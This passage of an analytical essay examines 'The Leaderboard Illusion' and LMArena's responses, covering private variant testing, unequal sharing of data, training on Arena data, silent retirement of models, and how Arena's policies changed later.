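The authors also tried private testing themselves, which gives their argument stronger support than assuming that scores follow a bell curve. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images as well as text. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena complained that the first version of the paper left out the margins of error LMArena had supplied. The revised version gives them as roughly 20 points either way for each copy. (LMArena reports slightly different scores for the two copies, 1054 and 1069.) If the margins are the usual 95% ones, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap is consistent with chance.

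LMArena takes this as a refutation, but the result also fits the authors' argument. The copies were identical, so any gap between their scores had to be chance, and a provider could have published the 1069 and withheld the 1052. Choosing the better of two copies this noisy adds about 6 points on average, but a single pair may give much more or much less, so the experiment can't measure the advantage. The four models that scored between the copies show how tightly packed the leaderboard is. LMArena is right that the copies' official ranks, which allow for overlapping margins of error, don't have to differ.

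The second experiment used two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error just overlap, but a direct calculation from those margins is a better test, and it gives two equally good models about a 3% chance of scoring this far apart. The versions may therefore differ in quality, though the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The authors describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, and if they chose them from a larger set, which is the kind of selection the paper is about, a wide gap is less surprising.

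Taken at face value, the pair implies that the true scores of such variants have a standard deviation of about 24 points, close to the value required in the revised simulation, but one pair is far too little evidence to rely on. Meta, Google and LMArena could answer the question directly, because they all hold the scores of real families of variants.

### What fresh votes do

LMArena also argues that the effect of lucky test scores fades, because voting continues after a model's release and the new votes played no part in selecting it. The site used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In its reply, LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would now mark the model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 more votes came in after release.

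How much this helps is simple to estimate, though LMArena did not publish the sum. If a score rests on n private votes and m fresh ones, about n / (n + m) of the original excess remains. An equal number of fresh votes halves it. Take LMArena's own figure of 11 points after 3,000 votes:

- after 2,000 fresh votes, when the label comes off, 6.6 points remain
- after 3,000 fresh votes, 5.5 points remain
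- after 27,000 fresh votes, about 1 point remains

The excess does tend to zero, as LMArena says, but more slowly than "quickly" suggests. The label appears while the score is least reliable, but it comes off when around half of the excess is still there. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the luck at once, but it would make the score less precise, since 2,000 votes give a margin of about 15 points either way and 5,000 give about 10.

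The threshold of ten was harder to defend, because a provider with exactly ten variants, the number the authors attributed to Google, would have avoided the label while getting most of the benefit.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since dropped the threshold. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), every model tested privately and then released has a "preliminary" score until it receives "enough fresh votes". The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule, which covers more models than the one LMArena first announced but no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough. The number matters because private testing can now end after as few as 1,000 votes. At that point, the score of the best of 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high, and reducing the excess to 2 points would take about 9,000 fresh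 votes.

The current policy addresses two of the earlier complaints. It openly states that providers may test multiple variants. To prevent a repeat of Llama 4, it also requires providers that want a score listed before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Arena will remove the score if the two differ.

Arena still shares the results of private tests only with the provider. LMArena says in its FAQ only that providers test different numbers of variants, depending on their needs. Someone who sees a new model in first place can tell that its score is preliminary, but not whether the model was the only variant tested or the best of thirty, so they can't estimate how much to subtract from the score.

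## Do unequal data and retired models distort the rankings?

Every battle on Chatbot Arena sends a user's request to two models, and the companies running those models can keep it. Singh and colleagues argue that the site distributes these requests very unequally, and that the companies that receive the most can use them to train their models to do well there. They also argue that the way the site retires models makes the ranking unreliable.

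### Who receives the requests

The authors estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley. Companies that test models privately probably received more than these estimates, because LMArena's published records omit battles with unreleased models.

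| Licence group | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own statistics from 27 April 2025 put it at 40.9%. The two sides define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues call a model open-source only if it has a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and they report models with more restrictive licences, such as Llama and Gemma, separately as open-weight. LMArena counts both groups as open. Their open-source and open-weight figures add up to 38.6%, so the sides barely disagree about the facts. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Singh and colleagues emphasise the proprietary share, 61.4%, which avoids the confusion.

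Openness is also a poor guide to which organizations benefit. The open models' share of the data includes Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and both companies are among those that received the most data. The four academic and non-profit institutions together received less than 1%.

### Why some models appear more often

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports the highest sampling rate that any of each provider's models reached on a single day. The peak was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

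These peaks exaggerate the usual differences. OpenAI's comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles on 28 February 2025, just after GPT-4.5 came out, and Reka's comes from 5 appearances in 151 battles. Google had 25 models in the crawled data and Reka had one, so Google also had more chances to record a high peak, which is the same selection effect that "The Leaderboard Illusion" criticises in private testing.

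Much of the pattern seems to depend on how new a model is. Google's 34% came from a private variant called "enigma", and none of Google's public models passed 10.6%. Microsoft's phi-4, which anyone can download, reached 12.6%, while the older proprietary Claude 3 Opus reached only 1.7%. Aya Expanse, whose treatment prompted the audit, peaked at 4.1%. But newness can't explain everything. Of two open models dating from March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 reached 10.6% that month and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 only 3.3%.

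LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. Large laboratories benefit most because they often have several of the best models. This is a sensible way to run a site that depends on visitors coming back, but it also gives more data to the companies already in the lead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the sampling rates inconsistent with the site's published policy, though an appendix cites the same policy as giving new models extra weight.

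Providers can also collect more requests by entering more models. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A provider that hosts its own model sees every request the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the provider often has to use public data or ask LMArena for 20% of the model's battles.

A low sampling rate doesn't by itself lower a model's score, so unequal data can distort the ranking only if providers use the requests they receive to improve their results.

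### What training on Arena data achieves

To test this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, each for about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, changing only the data mixture. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 English requests from the Arena.

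| Arena data in training | ArenaHard comparisons won | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The "112%" gain in the paper's abstract is this increase relative to the original win rate. Most of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data.

Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, stayed roughly flat. The authors conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and raise the possibility of overfitting, but the MMLU result isn't enough to establish either. Training on good conversations could make a model better at open-ended requests everywhere without improving its multiple-choice answers. A second open-ended test, with requests from another source, would have been a better comparison.

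LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 requests and an AI judge instead of human voters, so a higher score there is not the same as a higher score on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* defends the test by citing its 98.6% correlation with the site's human rankings. But that correlation was measured on a set of existing models, and it may not hold for a model trained on requests very similar to the test's.

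Later work gives more reason for caution about AI judges. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested rankings in which an AI judge compares every model with a single reference model, as in the authors' experiment. Across a dozen reference models, the rank correlation with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena (Kendall's tau) ran from 0.43 to 0.54, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 71% to 77% of pairs of models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that an AI judge misestimated the human win rates of all six models tested, and that such errors can change the models' order.

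LMArena is therefore right that the 112% does not measure a gain on the live site. But it offered no measurement of its own, and the experiment still makes it likely that training on Arena data helps a model perform better on the Arena. Arena says in its current policy that it shares conversations from private tests with providers "to help them improve their models".

### Repeated requests and new languages

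Old requests are more useful for training if users keep asking the same things. Singh and colleagues found that removing repeats from the requests Cohere's models had received cut the total by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

The overlap between months is smaller, and it is a better measure of what a provider can prepare for. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January, or 9% including those with nearly the same meaning. Memorising last month's requests would therefore help with less than a tenth of next month's. A provider may gain more from learning what kinds of request are common. Arena users favour some topics over others, and one collection of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

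The site has since made repetition less useful. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site strengthened its filter for repeated requests in July 2025. The filter now keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common requests and removes about 10% of all votes.

The mix of languages changed much more. The share of requests in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

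The figures after August 2024 appear to come only from battles involving Cohere's models, because the paper's public battle data ends that month. This makes the figures less precise but probably not badly biased, since users write their first request without knowing which models will answer.

### How many models were retired?

Under the policy in force during the audit, LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a better model at the same or a lower price. "The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that nobody can check such a rule, partly because "and/or" leaves unclear whether one condition is enough.

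"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. By this measure, 205 of 243 models were inactive, though LMArena officially listed only 47. The rate was 80% for proprietary models and 88–89% for open-weight and open-source ones.

The authors describe all 205 models as "silently deprecated", but their own percentages suggest a lower figure. They report that the official list covered 30% of proprietary models and 2.4% of open-weight ones, and that 64% of the silent retirements were open-weight or open-source. These percentages are consistent only if the 205 includes about 38 models from the official list, which leaves about 167 retired without notice. Those unannounced retirements covered half of all proprietary models and about 87% of all open ones. The two groups therefore differed far more in whether LMArena announced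 a retirement than in how often it retired models.

Some of these models may have become inactive without anyone deciding to remove them. "The Leaderboard Illusion" points out that the site gets a limited number of votes each day, so giving extra weight to new models and private variants leaves fewer battles for other models.

### Two simulations with invented models

"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses two simulations to show how retiring models could distort the ranking. In one, four models, A to D, compete in 1,000 battles that mostly involve one kind of task, then 1,000 that increasingly involve another. Model D is weak at the first task but strong at the second, except against A. From the first task to the second, its win rate rises from 10% to 80% against B and from 30% to 90% against C.

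If D stays for all 2,000 battles, B and C lose to it heavily in the second half. If the site retires D halfway, B and C avoid those losses and finish higher than they otherwise would, while A and D finish lower, which changes the order of the three remaining models.

The win rates are invented, so they show that this can happen, but not how often it does or how much it matters. The authors chose an extreme reversal. They also treat the ranking from all 2,000 battles as the true one, although someone choosing a model today might care only about the newer task.

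*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found pairs of models that English, Chinese, Polish and Russian users ranked in different orders. These pairs are the most extreme in the data, so they don't show that such disagreements are common. If the site retires a model that Russian speakers like and the share of Russian requests then grows, the model's score will stay too low.

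The tasks are still changing. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Arena says these battles contain longer and harder requests, with more programming. Models retired before March 2026, when the company began collecting these votes, were never included in these battles.

The other simulation concerns sparse comparisons. It uses 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. When any two models can be paired, the calculation recovers the correct order. When only certain pairs are allowed, it gets the bottom four wrong.

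They connect this to the Bradley–Terry requirement that battles link all the models. Strictly, for any division of the models into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other, or no finite estimate exists.

Retiring a model doesn't disconnect the models its past battles linked, because those battles stay in the record. Arena confirmed in August 2025 that battles with retired models still count towards the scores of the others. The record would split only if the site replaced nearly all its models at once, so that the new ones never met the old. Singh and colleagues say that the record could split, but they don't show that it has. A more realistic danger is that only a few battles connect old models to new ones, which would make comparisons between them uncertain.

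Two later studies help to judge that danger. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) kept the number of comparisons fixed but reduced the number of different pairs of models it compared. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.61 with the full one when it used 4.4% of all pairs, the fewest that still connected every model. With modestly more pairs, the correlation rose above 0.8.

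*Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) resampled real votes on the 30 Arena models with the most comparisons. One design kept adding comparisons within groups of three models, while the other spread the same number across all the models. The results suggest that the pattern of pairings affects accuracy more than the number of battles per model. The audit is right that pairings matter, but a ranking can stay accurate with many pairs missing if the rest are well spread.

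### The five recommendations and what happened to them

Singh and colleagues ended their paper with five recommendations. LMArena replied to some of them in 2025, and Arena's current policy shows which ones it has adopted.

| Recommendation | LMArena's response in 2025 | Policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every private score, with no withdrawals | A "provisional" label for some scores | Only the provider receives private results |
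| Limit private variants, for example to three at once | A promise to state openly that everyone may test several | No limit except the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | A promise of clearer retirement rules | No quotas by licence |
| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty | A defence of showing the best models more often | "Typically uniform" sampling, with adjustments |
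| List every retired model | A promise to mark them | A public list |

Only the last has clearly become policy. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced the public list on 15 June 2025.

The fourth recommendation would return to a sampling rule that the Arena's own researchers had proposed. If a pair of models has met n times and its results have variance v, the site would choose that pair with a probability proportional to

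√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

The sampling rule would choose each pair of models in proportion to how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 10 battles would be chosen about 930 times as often as one with 1,000. New models would still get extra battles, but famous ones would not get more just because visitors enjoy using them.

Since July 2025, Arena has instead given less weight to battles between models that appear often, which it says keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. Reweighting can correct for how often models appear, but it can't fill in a retired model's missing results on new kinds of request, and it doesn't change who receives the data.

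Arena's sampling policy has become less specific. The April 2026 version included "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of an adjustment, but the current one does not. Both versions require at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of them. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles, which would give them 40% of all appearances.

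Under its current policy, LMArena also promises to release only "a fraction" of its data. In mid-2025 it had said it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July, so that others could reproduce the rankings. In September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still described a set of 135,634 votes ending in July 2025 as the latest public release. If no newer set exists, outsiders can't check how Arena pairs today's models.

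### How stable is the ranking?

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes. When voters compared two versions of the same model, their votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. The researchers attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. The scores therefore understate how clearly a new version beats the old one, but correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

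The top places are more fragile because little separates the leading models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the most influential votes and found that removing very few of them could change which models came top. This is a worst case, since removing the same number of votes at random would usually have much less effect.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that providers can still gain places by submitting copies of a competitive model. In its simplest example, n providers each have one equally good model, and one of them enters k copies, counting the original. That provider's chance of first place becomes k / (k + n − 1). With ten providers, entering ten copies raises the chance from 10% to about 53%. The study proposes a ranking method called You-Rank-We-Rank to reduce this advantage.
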